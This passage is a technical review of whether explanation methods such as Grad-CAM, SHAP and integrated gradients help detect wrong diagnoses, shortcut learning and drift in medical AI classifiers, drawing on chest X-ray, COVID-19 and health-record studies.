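Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, studied this question using VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from Hanoi on which several radiologists drew boxes around the abnormalities. They used integrated gradients to make 1,528 heatmaps from three networks. When a network named the wrong disease, its map still placed more attribution on the abnormal areas than expected by chance. The networks also missed diseases that their maps had highlighted. Such cases made up 51.4% of one transformer's missed findings, including every enlarged heart it missed.

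Poor overlap with the boxes was not a reliable sign of error either. Even for correct outputs, at most 15.3% of any network's attribution fell inside the boxes. Zain and colleagues conclude that hospitals checking a model before use should not treat overlap as evidence of a correct diagnosis. They used only one collection, and their rule for choosing which outputs to explain left out three important findings, including collapsed lung. One of the three networks also narrowly failed the weight-randomisation test, so its maps are less trustworthy.

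### A test at three hospital sites

None of these studies measured whether the heatmap helps identify wrong diagnoses at a new hospital better than the model's confidence does alone. Chapagai and colleagues designed their study to test this. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from the NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. The Hanoi images come from VinDr-CXR, the collection that Zain and colleagues used.

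The networks checked each X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Each pairing of an X-ray with a finding counts as one decision, which gives 303,768 decisions per network. A flag is a decision that the finding is present. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors for a warning to catch.

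As a measure of location they used anatomical enrichment, which compares the share of attribution on the chest with the share of the image that the chest covers. Before the analysis they wrote down three hypotheses:

- H1: for the same finding, the explanations of flags are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- H2: wrong flags have lower enrichment than correct ones.
- H3: adding enrichment to the model's confidence improves error detection at a new hospital.

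H1 held for DenseNet-121 when each finding was compared separately. At Stanford, enrichment fell for five of the six findings with enough flags to compare. For an enlarged heart, the median fell from 1.94 to 1.71. In Hanoi, enrichment fell for four of ten findings, and it did not rise for any finding at either site. The median over all flags together hardly changed, from 1.60 to 1.59 at both sites, because the mix of findings also changed. For example, infiltration, a vague shadowing of the lung, had the lowest enrichment of these findings and made up 22% of the flags at the NIH, but the Stanford labels don't include it. H1 failed for the transformer, whose enrichment rose for some findings and fell for others. A change in enrichment might still help a hospital monitor a whole population of patients, but its direction did not show whether diagnoses had become less reliable.

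For H2 and H3, the researchers computed the failure-detection AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They used two confidence measures: the decision margin and the difference between the network's scores for an X-ray and its mirror image. They combined these measures, with and without enrichment, using logistic regression fitted on half of the NIH test patients.

| Network and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Margin and mirror | Margin, mirror and enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
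|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.002 |

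Enrichment was clearly informative in only one of the six rows, DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, and even there the margin was more informative. For the transformer at the NIH, enrichment was slightly above chance. The results therefore gave H2 very limited support.

H3 had no support. The largest improvement for flags was 0.005, and the 95% confidence intervals rule out any gain above 0.011. That limit also holds for findings the networks did not report. This result is more informative than finding no effect in a small study, because it limits how large the effect could be.

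The immediate reason is that the heatmaps for wrong flags were concentrated on the chest, much like those for correct flags. DenseNet-121's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1, the value for an even spread. A rule that looked for attribution outside the chest would therefore have caught very few flags.

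An earlier attempt within a single dataset also found little. In *Explainable AI for Chest X-Ray Diagnostics* (2026), Ademola and Bodhani combined explanation quality with confidence to decide which cases to pass to a clinician. Chapagai and colleagues describe the gains as marginal.

### Choosing which flags to accept

An AUROC is hard to translate into numbers of patients, so the Hanoi X-rays, where enrichment did best, serve as an example. DenseNet-121 raised 1,160 flags there, and 656 (56.6%) were wrong. Suppose the hospital accepts half of the flags (580) and sends the rest to a radiologist.

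| How the hospital chooses the 580 flags to accept | Wrong flags accepted | Correct flags sent for review |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 328 | 252 |
| Highest enrichment | 292 | 216 |
| Largest margin | 244 | 168 |

Choosing flags by enrichment accepts 36 fewer errors than choosing at random, while choosing by margin accepts 84 fewer. At the NIH, enrichment did slightly worse than random: 64.8% of the accepted flags were errors, compared with 63.6% of all flags.

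Neither signal makes the accepted flags safe. With the margin, 42% are still wrong. Part of the problem is that the thresholds came from the NIH and did not suit the other sites. Both networks missed almost all the oedema at Stanford, although they still ranked patients with oedema above those without it reasonably well (AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.76). Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds with a sample of local patients before using such a model.

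### Why the relation reversed between hospitals

Adding DenseNet-121's enrichment made the warnings worse in Hanoi, because the logistic regression had learned the wrong sign. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the regression gave enrichment a weight of −0.07. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right, but the negative weight made the combined detector rate them as less reliable.

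Adding the mirror-image measure also lowered the AUROC in Hanoi, from 0.685 to 0.669. Any weight learned at one hospital can fail at another, including the weight of a confidence measure. The margin alone avoided this problem because a single score needs no weights.

LIME and SHAP showed the same reversal for DenseNet-121 on smaller samples. The AUROC of enrichment rose from 0.496 at the NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP. The reversal therefore seems to come from the network and the hospitals rather than from Grad-CAM.

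Chapagai and colleagues think the mix of findings explains much of it. In an invented example, two hospitals each have 100 flags for an enlarged heart, all with an enrichment of 1.9, and 100 flags for infiltration, all with an enrichment of 1.4. Enrichment can't distinguish correct flags from wrong ones within either group, because every flag in the group has the same value.

| | Wrong heart flags | Wrong infiltration flags | AUROC of enrichment over all flags |
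|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Hospital B | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.60 |

In both hospitals, a high enrichment indicates only that the flag is about the heart, although it seems to indicate an error in hospital A and a correct flag in hospital B.

The real data fit this explanation. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, DenseNet-121's median AUROC for enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so most of the difference between the hospitals disappeared. For DenseNet-121, enrichment beat chance in 3 of the 20 combinations of finding and site that had enough flags to test. For the transformer, it beat chance in none of 23 and was below chance in 6. The margin beat chance in 14 of the 20 combinations for DenseNet-121 and 18 of the 23 for the transformer.

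The paper mentions two other possible causes. Panels of five radiologists labelled the Hanoi images, but a program extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Some of the "wrong" flags in the NIH images are therefore probably real findings that the labels missed. The X-ray technique also differed. In Hanoi the beam always passed from back to front, while for 38% of the NIH images it passed from front to back, which is common for patients too ill to stand.

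They also refitted the regression at each site, because local data could correct the sign of the weight. Enrichment then received a positive weight of 0.35 in Hanoi, but the AUROC for flags rose by only 0.009, and the confidence interval (−0.008 to 0.024) includes zero.

### A heatmap that adds up to the score

In networks like DenseNet-121, the heatmap is in effect the score spread over the image, but its location could still have been useful.

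The last convolutional layer of DenseNet-121 produces 1,024 grids, each with 10 × 10 cells. Let $A_k(u,v)$ be the value of grid $k$ in cell $(u,v)$, and let each grid have $H \times W$ cells. The network averages each grid, multiplies the average by a weight $w_{kc}$ for the finding $c$, adds up the results and adds a constant $b_c$, called the bias. The score for the finding is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)$$

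The class activation map uses the same grids and weights but skips the averaging, which leaves one value for each cell:

$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v)$$

Adding up the map over all its cells, and changing the order of the two sums, gives

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

The total is therefore the number of cells times the difference between the score and the bias. By the first equation, Grad-CAM weights each grid by the sensitivity $w_{kc}/HW$, so the Grad-CAM map is the positive part of this map divided by the number of cells.

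But the equation fixes only the total. For example, an invented map might have four cells, the top two on the chest and the bottom two on the background.

| | Chest cells | Background cells | Total | Score minus bias | Enrichment after removing negative values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray 1 | 6, 2 | 0, −4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| X-ray 2 | 0, −4 | 6, 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The two X-rays have the same score and margin, but their enrichment is as different as it can be.

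Among flags, the correlation between enrichment and the margin was never stronger than 0.15 in either direction, so enrichment added information beyond confidence. But that information had little to do with whether the flag was right. Chapagai and colleagues suggest this is because a network makes a confident false report when it finds strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence is in the chest, just as it is for a true report.

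The equation does not apply to the transformer, which has no averaging step of this kind. The transformer's results were just as negative, so the failure of enrichment does not depend on the equation.

### Missed findings

Heatmaps did somewhat better on diseases that the networks failed to report. For DenseNet-121, the evidence was more concentrated for missed findings than for correct negatives, the reverse of what a designer would expect. The AUROC of enrichment was 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Reversing the score would give 0.649, 0.700 and 0.779, because an AUROC below 0.5 is as informative as one equally far above it.

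Most of these cases are near misses, in which the network found evidence in the chest but not quite enough to pass the threshold. The margin also detects near misses, because their scores lie just below the threshold. Its AUROCs were 0.830, 0.697 and 0.842, so reversed enrichment was about as good as the margin at Stanford.

Adding enrichment to the confidence measures hardly helped when the weights were learned at the NIH. Refitting the weights at each site brought the only clear gains in the study. For missed findings at Stanford, the AUROC rose by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. In Hanoi it rose by 0.024 for DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121's weight for enrichment was −0.50 at Stanford and −0.71 in Hanoi, compared with −0.01 at the NIH, so a hospital could not have used weights learned elsewhere.

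A missed collapsed lung is usually more dangerous than a false report of one. But refitting requires local X-rays with reliable diagnoses. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use those X-rays to reset its thresholds and confidence scores, though they did not compare the two uses. They added the refitting after the planned analysis and describe it as exploratory.

### Would a finer measure of location do better?

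The most serious objection to this study is that enrichment treats the whole chest as the right place. A heatmap gets full marks even if it highlights the wrong lung, or highlights the lungs when the finding is an enlarged heart. A stricter measure could use a different region for each finding, such as the heart for an enlarged heart and the edges of the lungs for fluid around them.

Chapagai and colleagues did compare heatmaps with the exact locations where radiologists had marked disease. In a pointing game on 520 findings from Stanford, the peak of DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked area in 57.5% of cases, and the transformer's did in 38.1%. Radiologists asked to mark one representative point succeeded in 88.8%. The results varied widely by finding. DenseNet-121's peak was on the enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases in the NIH images, but on thickening of the lung's lining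 in only 5.3% of cases in the Hanoi images.

One result from DenseNet-121 supports the idea that exact location carries information. The network's peak was in the right place for 54.1% of all the findings that radiologists had marked at Stanford, but for 68.7% of those it had reported, so it apparently located the diseases it recognised better than the ones it missed. The transformer showed the opposite, with its peak in the right place for 36.8% of all findings but only 15.1% of those it had reported. In any case, this comparison requires the radiologists' outlines, and a hospital that already had those would not need the warning.

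Chapagai and colleagues did not try attribution methods designed for transformers, although Grad-CAM suited their transformer poorly. Between 21% and 51% of its flags had an enrichment below 1. LIME and SHAP did no better on that network, with AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site. Some findings were rare, with only 10 lung lesions and 16 collapsed lungs at Stanford. The experiment did not include radiologists as users, so it did not test what a person would do with the heatmaps.

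Whether the spread of attribution helps reveal errors also remains partly open. Enrichment measures how much attribution is on the chest, not how scattered it is, so the study does not directly contradict the entropy result for blood cells. Researchers could easily test this directly on the blood-cell data by fitting one error detector with confidence alone and another with confidence and entropy, then comparing them on patients from another hospital.

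### How good is confidence as a warning?

Confidence was the best general signal in the three-site study, but its AUROC for flags was only 0.61 to 0.69. Another signal could help more when a model's confidence is unreliable.

Researchers have tried for years to improve on simple confidence scores. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores and concluded in 2022 that failure detection was far from solved. They found that a method can be better at recognising unfamiliar images without being better at finding errors among ordinary images from the same source. *Failure detection in biomedical image classification under realistic distribution shifts* (Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues, 2026) extended such comparisons to realistic changes in the data. Chapagai and colleagues cite this work as further evidence that no confidence score consistently beats the simple ones. Explanations are therefore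 like many other signals that seemed promising but added little.

Confidence can also fail badly as a warning of error. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that use patient records, chest X-rays or both to identify 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. They removed the most uncertain predictions step by step, as if referring them to a doctor, and measured how well the model separated sick from healthy patients among those who remained (AUROC). The AUROC of the best standard model, MedFuse, fell from 0.739 for all patients to an average of 0.705 over the steps, although removing uncertain cases should have raised it. It also fell for the other four standard models.

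They attribute this to poor calibration for patients who have the condition. MedFuse's probabilities were off by an average of only 2.1 percentage points over all patients, but by 49.2 points among patients with the condition and 8.9 among those without it. Conditions with larger errors among the patients who had them tended to have worse results when the model referred its uncertain cases. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised MedFuse's average from 0.705 to 0.764, but the benefit varied between conditions and was rarely statistically significant.

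The 49-point error is less alarming than it sounds because it is calculated by grouping patients by their true condition. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and a model gives every patient a 10% risk. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, yet they are off by 90 points among patients with the disease. Some of the reported error therefore reflects how rare the conditions are and how hard the patients are to tell apart.

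A fall in AUROC among the remaining patients also does not mean that the model made more mistakes on them. For a rare disease, a model might give most sick patients a risk of 30% and most healthy ones 2%. The system refers the 30% cases first because they are the most uncertain, which is what a doctor would want. The sick patients who remain have a predicted risk of 2%, so the model cannot distinguish them from healthy people, and the AUROC falls. These patients are still in danger, because the model is confidently wrong about them and its confidence would not reveal the error. Lechuga López and colleagues did not test explanations, so it is unknown whether a heatmap would have identified any of these patients.

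Any such signal, whether from confidence or a heatmap, also needs a cut-off. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* tested warnings for software that outlines the liver on scans, using clinical data from 73 sites in eight countries. It notes that setting a cut-off requires known failures and successes from the place where the software will run, and that an updated model may need a new cut-off. This is harder with good models because they rarely fail. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases, a hospital has to check about 2,500 cases to find 50 failures.

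## Can attributions expose a model that relies on the wrong evidence?

Even when attributions cannot identify a wrong diagnosis, they may help to identify a faulty model. A shortcut, such as recognising a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it, affects many patients in the same way, so an auditor can look for a pattern across hundreds of explanations. The auditor can also test a suspected shortcut by editing images or retraining the model, which would take too long while a patient is waiting for a diagnosis.

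### Two faults that attributions helped to find

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built similar networks to find out what they had learned. The training data combined 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 NIH X-rays of patients without it. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks did no better, and the loss remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

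Heatmaps suggested a reason. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the markers that label the patient's left or right side, arrows added to the images, and the image edges. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added side markers and changed the borders.

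DeGrave and colleagues then tested these suspicions by editing images. Replacing an X-ray's side marker with one typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Both changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

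The poor results in Valencia revealed a problem before anyone looked at a heatmap. But a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. The researchers found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of images, and that the positioning shortcut partly carried over. They conclude that developers should have to examine a model's explanations before a hospital uses it.

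Attributions exposed a different kind of fault in health records. Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, trained a network to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of high blood pressure within three years. They computed SHAP values for 5,000 patients, added them up for each item in the records and showed the top items to a clinician. Some were drugs for high blood pressure. The team had meant to exclude people who take these drugs, because they probably already have the condition, but misspellings, coding errors and missing drug categories had let some through.

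After the team removed these patients and retrained the network, its AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.922, because the removed patients had been easy to classify. The mistake had barely inflated the AUROC, so the AUROC alone would not have revealed it.

Health records suit this kind of audit because each item has a name and means the same thing for every patient, so it makes sense to add up a drug's scores across patients. Adding up the scores for one pixel helps only if the shortcut is in the same place in every image. The audit also needed a clinician to recognise that a treatment was predicting the disease it treats. Other findings were harder to judge. For example, one of the top predictors in the team's model of heart attacks was an assessment of the patient's risk of falling, which may have stood in for age and frailty.

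### Comparing correct and incorrect outputs

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic way to search for faults. Item 12 of the 14-item checklist asks developers to sort test patients into true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. For each group, the developers find the variables with the highest attributions and compute each one's frequency, mean and standard deviation. For images, they should at least compare the heatmaps by eye, and can also compute correlations between them. Repeating the analysis on random resamples of the patients shows how much of a difference could be due to chance.

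Suppose a sepsis model raises 100 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Lactate has the highest attribution in 70 of the correct alarms but 30 of the false ones. The number of blood tests ordered has the highest attribution in 10 of the correct alarms and 50 of the false ones. An auditor would suspect that the model treats a doctor's worry, reflected in the number of tests, as evidence of infection.

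This example compares two groups that received the same output. This matters because SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so their total must be higher for false positives than for true negatives. A difference in SHAP values between false positives and true negatives may therefore show only that the model classified them differently.

Brankovic and colleagues warn that the top variables may overlap between correct and incorrect outputs. *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* (Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports such an overlap in a model that predicts whether a severely ill patient will benefit from a slow, continuous form of dialysis. The ten variables with the largest SHAP values overall were mostly the same as the top ten in each of the four groups.

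Some overlap is expected because the model applies the same rules to everyone. Ranking variables by the average size of their attributions also discards the direction of each effect. Two analyses that did not use attributions revealed more about the errors. The researchers used a decision tree to find groups of patients for whom the model made many errors, and it picked out different conditions, laboratory tests and drugs from those in the SHAP ranking. They also compared the patients' data directly and found that false positives differed significantly from true negatives in 36 variables, and false negatives from true positives in 10. Some of the largest differences were in variables that mattered to the predictions, as expected when the compared groups received opposite outputs.

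Simply dividing the performance figures by group revealed another problem. The model's AUROC was 0.848 overall, but only 0.770 and 0.796 among the patients who received the dialysis at the two hospital systems. The overall figure also included control patients who never received it, all of whom Zamanzadeh and colleagues had labelled as people who should not start. Much of the model's apparent accuracy probably came from identifying patients who were never candidates for the treatment.

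### Comparing groups of patients

Item 11 of the checklist asks developers to report how they used explanations to look for bias. An unusually large attribution for age, race or gender might be a warning sign, and Brankovic and colleagues suggest examining it alongside measures of the model's fairness.

Unequal performance doesn't always show up in the attributions, however. In their study of diabetic eye disease, Djoumessi and Berens found that their network detected 77% of affected eyes in patients of Indian origin but only 54% in Caucasian patients. The groups' average heatmaps should have differed if the network had used different parts of the retina in different ethnic groups, but the consistency scores of the five groups were all within 0.03 of one another with either heatmap method. An alarm based on this score would not have detected the 23-point gap in sensitivity.

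If anything, groups with more consistent heatmaps had lower sensitivity, with rank correlations of −0.80 and −0.60 for the two methods. But with five groups, only a perfect rank correlation would be statistically significant. The consistency scores also remained fairly high when the researchers compared only patients with equally severe disease. With one method, they were 0.79 to 0.87 for the mildest grade and 0.87 to 0.90 for the next.

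The score was unlikely to detect the gap because Djoumessi and Berens used only images the network had classified correctly, which left out the missed cases that caused the gap. Averaging also hides differences between individual eyes. The researchers acknowledge both limits and plan to study the failures. Their result still shows that similar heatmaps are not evidence of equal performance. The network may use the same parts of the image in every group but recognise the disease less well in some groups, perhaps because the lesions or the photographs look different.

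### Variables that matter to the model but not to the disease

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) shows that an auditor can be wrong to conclude that a model is faulty because an apparently irrelevant variable ranks near the top. The variable may be a suppressor, which has no association with the disease but helps the model remove noise from another variable.

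Suppose that $d$ is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and $n$ is a background level that varies between patients for unrelated reasons. One measurement picks up both, and another picks up only the background:

$$x_1 = d + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best model subtracts the background, because $x_1 - x_2 = d$. As in the earlier lactate example, each SHAP value is the feature's weight (here 1 or −1) times the feature's difference from its average. If half of the patients are sick and the background is 2 or 8 equally often, the averages are 5.5 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$.

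| Patient | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, high background | 9 | 8 | +3.5 | −3 | 1 |
| Healthy, high background | 8 | 8 | +2.5 | −3 | 0 |
| Sick, low background | 3 | 2 | −2.5 | +3 | 1 |
| Healthy, low background | 2 | 2 | −3.5 | +3 | 0 |

The average size of the SHAP values is 3 for both measurements, so they would rank as equally important. Yet $x_2$ has the same values in sick and healthy patients, so an alarm for reliance on irrelevant variables would flag this model even though all its outputs are correct. Removing $x_2$ would make the model less accurate, because a healthy patient can have an $x_1$ of 8 and a sick patient an $x_1$ of 3.

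Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. An auditor who saw a large attribution for age might wrongly conclude that the model is biased by age.

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients can all assign importance to suppressors. Deletion tests do not reveal this problem, because removing a suppressor lowers the model's performance.

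A defender of these methods can reply that the attributions in the table are correct, because the model does use $x_2$ and changing $x_2$ would change the output. On this view, the mistake is to infer that $x_2$ is evidence of the disease. Haufe and colleagues respond that users make this inference all the time, and that developers rarely specify which conclusions their methods support. They want developers to start with the question a user needs answered, define mathematically what a correct answer would be, and only then design a method. They also want developers to test the method by proof and on artificial data with known answers.

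One proposed requirement is that a variable should receive a significant score only if it is associated with the disease. The Pattern method meets this requirement in the example by relating each variable separately to the model's output. Because $x_2$ averages 5 whether the output is 0 or 1, its score is zero. But Pattern can give a nonzero score to a variable that the model ignores if that variable is correlated with the output.

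An auditor therefore needs to check both whether changing the variable changes the output and whether the variable is associated with the diagnosis in the training data. Both are true of a shortcut such as the chest drain, but only the first is true of a pure suppressor. Both are also true of a symptom, so telling a symptom from a shortcut still takes clinical knowledge. A suppressor can also be harmful. If another hospital measured the background on a different scale, subtracting it would introduce errors.

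### Shortcuts that stay hidden

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the opposite problem, in which the model relies on a shortcut and the auditor fails to notice it. They planted shortcuts in training images so they would know the right answer. In one version, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. In others, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images led the model to choose the class paired with it in training more than 85% of the time.

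When the tag was in the image, all four attribution methods tended to highlight it. Their maps of the hand X-rays scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, and blurring doesn't add an object for it to highlight.

An auditor can see the tag highlighted only in images that contain it. If 1% of a hospital's X-rays carry a tag, an auditor who inspects 50 random heatmaps has about a 60% chance of seeing no tagged images. The maps also tended to give false alarms, marking the tag when the model did not rely on it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map.

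The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For models that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations. Among participants who had not heard about possible shortcuts, it was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations may have made these participants more hesitant, but did not lead them to reject the models. The median fell to 2 only among participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw concept scores (TCAV). Adebayo and colleagues conclude that auditors can use explanations to confirm a visible shortcut they already suspect.

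Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. When they compared artificial heatmaps with the ideal map, pure noise scored 0.965, close to a perfect heatmap's 1.0. They proposed a more direct test. They trained 200 networks on simple pictures of shapes, 100 with a planted shortcut and 100 without, and then trained a classifier to tell which kind of network had produced a given heatmap.

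The classifier was right on 80% of heatmaps from networks it had not seen before when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 84% to 90% even on heatmaps of pictures from the affected class that did not contain the shortcut. The heatmaps therefore contained information about the shortcut, and the researchers note that people often cannot see it.

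However, the classifier had learned from 70 other networks with the same shortcut, so the shortcut was not really unknown. A hospital using this method would have to guess which shortcuts to plant in its training examples, and medical images are much more complicated than pictures of shapes.

Auditors who have to guess at a shortcut anyway can also test the data for it directly, which can reveal diffuse properties that heatmaps miss. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a classifier can separate patients with COVID-19 from those without it, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

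Even when auditors know about a shortcut, the location of the attribution may not show whether retraining has removed it. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks on chest X-rays in which 90% of the pneumonia cases had the same beam direction. Most pneumonia cases in the test images had the opposite direction, so a network that relied on direction would do worse than guessing. The researchers also tried training methods that discourage a network from using anything outside the areas marked as diseased, and measured how much the integrated-gradients maps overlapped those areas.

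| Training method | AUROC on the test images | Overlap with the marked disease (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| GradMask: penalises attribution outside the marked area | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff: penalises changes in the network's internal features when the outside is scrambled | 0.68 | 0.02 |

The network with the best diagnoses had the least overlap. An auditor who chose by overlap would have picked GradMask, which did no better than guessing. In a similar test with enlarged hearts, where the shortcut was the hospital, both methods improved the overlap and slightly improved the diagnoses. Greater overlap can therefore accompany better diagnoses, but an auditor cannot rely on it. Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small and the differences between training and test images were extreme. They also note that a shortcut can lie inside the marked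 area, where the training methods would not stop the network from using it and the overlap would not reveal it.

### What the mathematics rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that some of these failures are unavoidable for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change from the baseline output. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate function of each variable, a variable's attribution depends only on its own function.

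Suppose an auditor uses such an attribution to decide whether the output responds to small changes in a variable, such as the brightness of a watermark. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the theorem shows that every decision rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where each quantity is the rule's worst result over all the models it might face. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

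Suppose, for example, that a model predicts risk from a single blood marker, whose value is 0 at baseline and 1 for the patient. By completeness, the attribution must equal the predicted risk at 1 minus the predicted risk at 0.

| Model | Risk at 0 | Risk at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a small change near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rises early, then stays flat | 10% | 40% | +30 points | None |
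| B: stays flat, then rises steeply around 1 | 10% | 40% | +30 points | Large |
| C: rises, then falls steeply around 1 | 10% | 10% | 0 | Large |

Models A and B have the same attribution although only B responds to small changes. Model C has an attribution of zero but is very sensitive to the marker. The plain gradient, which measures the slope at the patient's own value, would distinguish A from B, but it is reliable only for very small changes.

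The theorem describes the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable on a hospital's model. But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The image test was demanding because it concerned individual pixels, while an auditor usually cares about a larger object such as a tag. The theorem also concerns conclusions drawn from the attributions for a single case, so it does not directly rule out the approach of Grout and colleagues, who combined thousands of explanations and asked a clinician to interpret them.

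*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on rankings of variables for a whole model. If two kidney tests are strongly correlated, two equally accurate models might rely mainly on different ones. A ranking that must place one test above the other then cannot be both faithful to what each model relies on and stable, meaning the same for both models. An auditor can avoid the contradiction by reporting the two tests as a tie. Otherwise, the "most important variable" in an audit may change when the developers retrain the model.

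Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature in question many times and recording the model's output. DeGrave and colleagues did much the same when they swapped side markers, after heatmaps had suggested what to change. Editing can also mislead, because a model may react to an unnatural-looking patch whatever it contains. DeGrave and colleagues checked for this by swapping random patches.

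## Can changing explanations warn that a deployed model is failing?

An audit describes a model only at the time it is done. Later, a laboratory may replace an analyser, a new infection may spread, or doctors may start treating patients earlier. Measuring the error rate after such changes requires true diagnoses or outcomes, which arrive late or never. If a model predicts death within two weeks, the hospital has to wait two weeks to check the prediction. If software classifies an X-ray as normal, nobody may ever do the scan that would reveal a mistake.

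Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, distinguishes monitoring that uses the true answers from monitoring that happens before anyone acts on a prediction. Before the answers arrive, a hospital can watch the inputs, the outputs or the attributions. Attributions are appealing because they depend on both the patients' data and how the model uses it.

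### Training a classifier to detect the change

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a test for models that use tables of variables, such as laboratory results:

1. Set aside some reference patients whom the model did not see in training.
2. Compute the SHAP values for each reference patient, which gives one row of numbers per patient.
3. Do the same for the new patients, whose diagnoses are still unknown.
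4. Label the reference rows 0 and the new rows 1, and train a second classifier on half of the rows to tell the groups apart.
5. Measure the second classifier's AUROC on the other half.

An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the groups apart, and one near 1 means the attributions have changed greatly. The result describes a group of patients and cannot identify which of them were misdiagnosed. If the second classifier is a logistic regression, its weights also show which variables' attributions changed.

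### Cases where inputs and attributions give different answers

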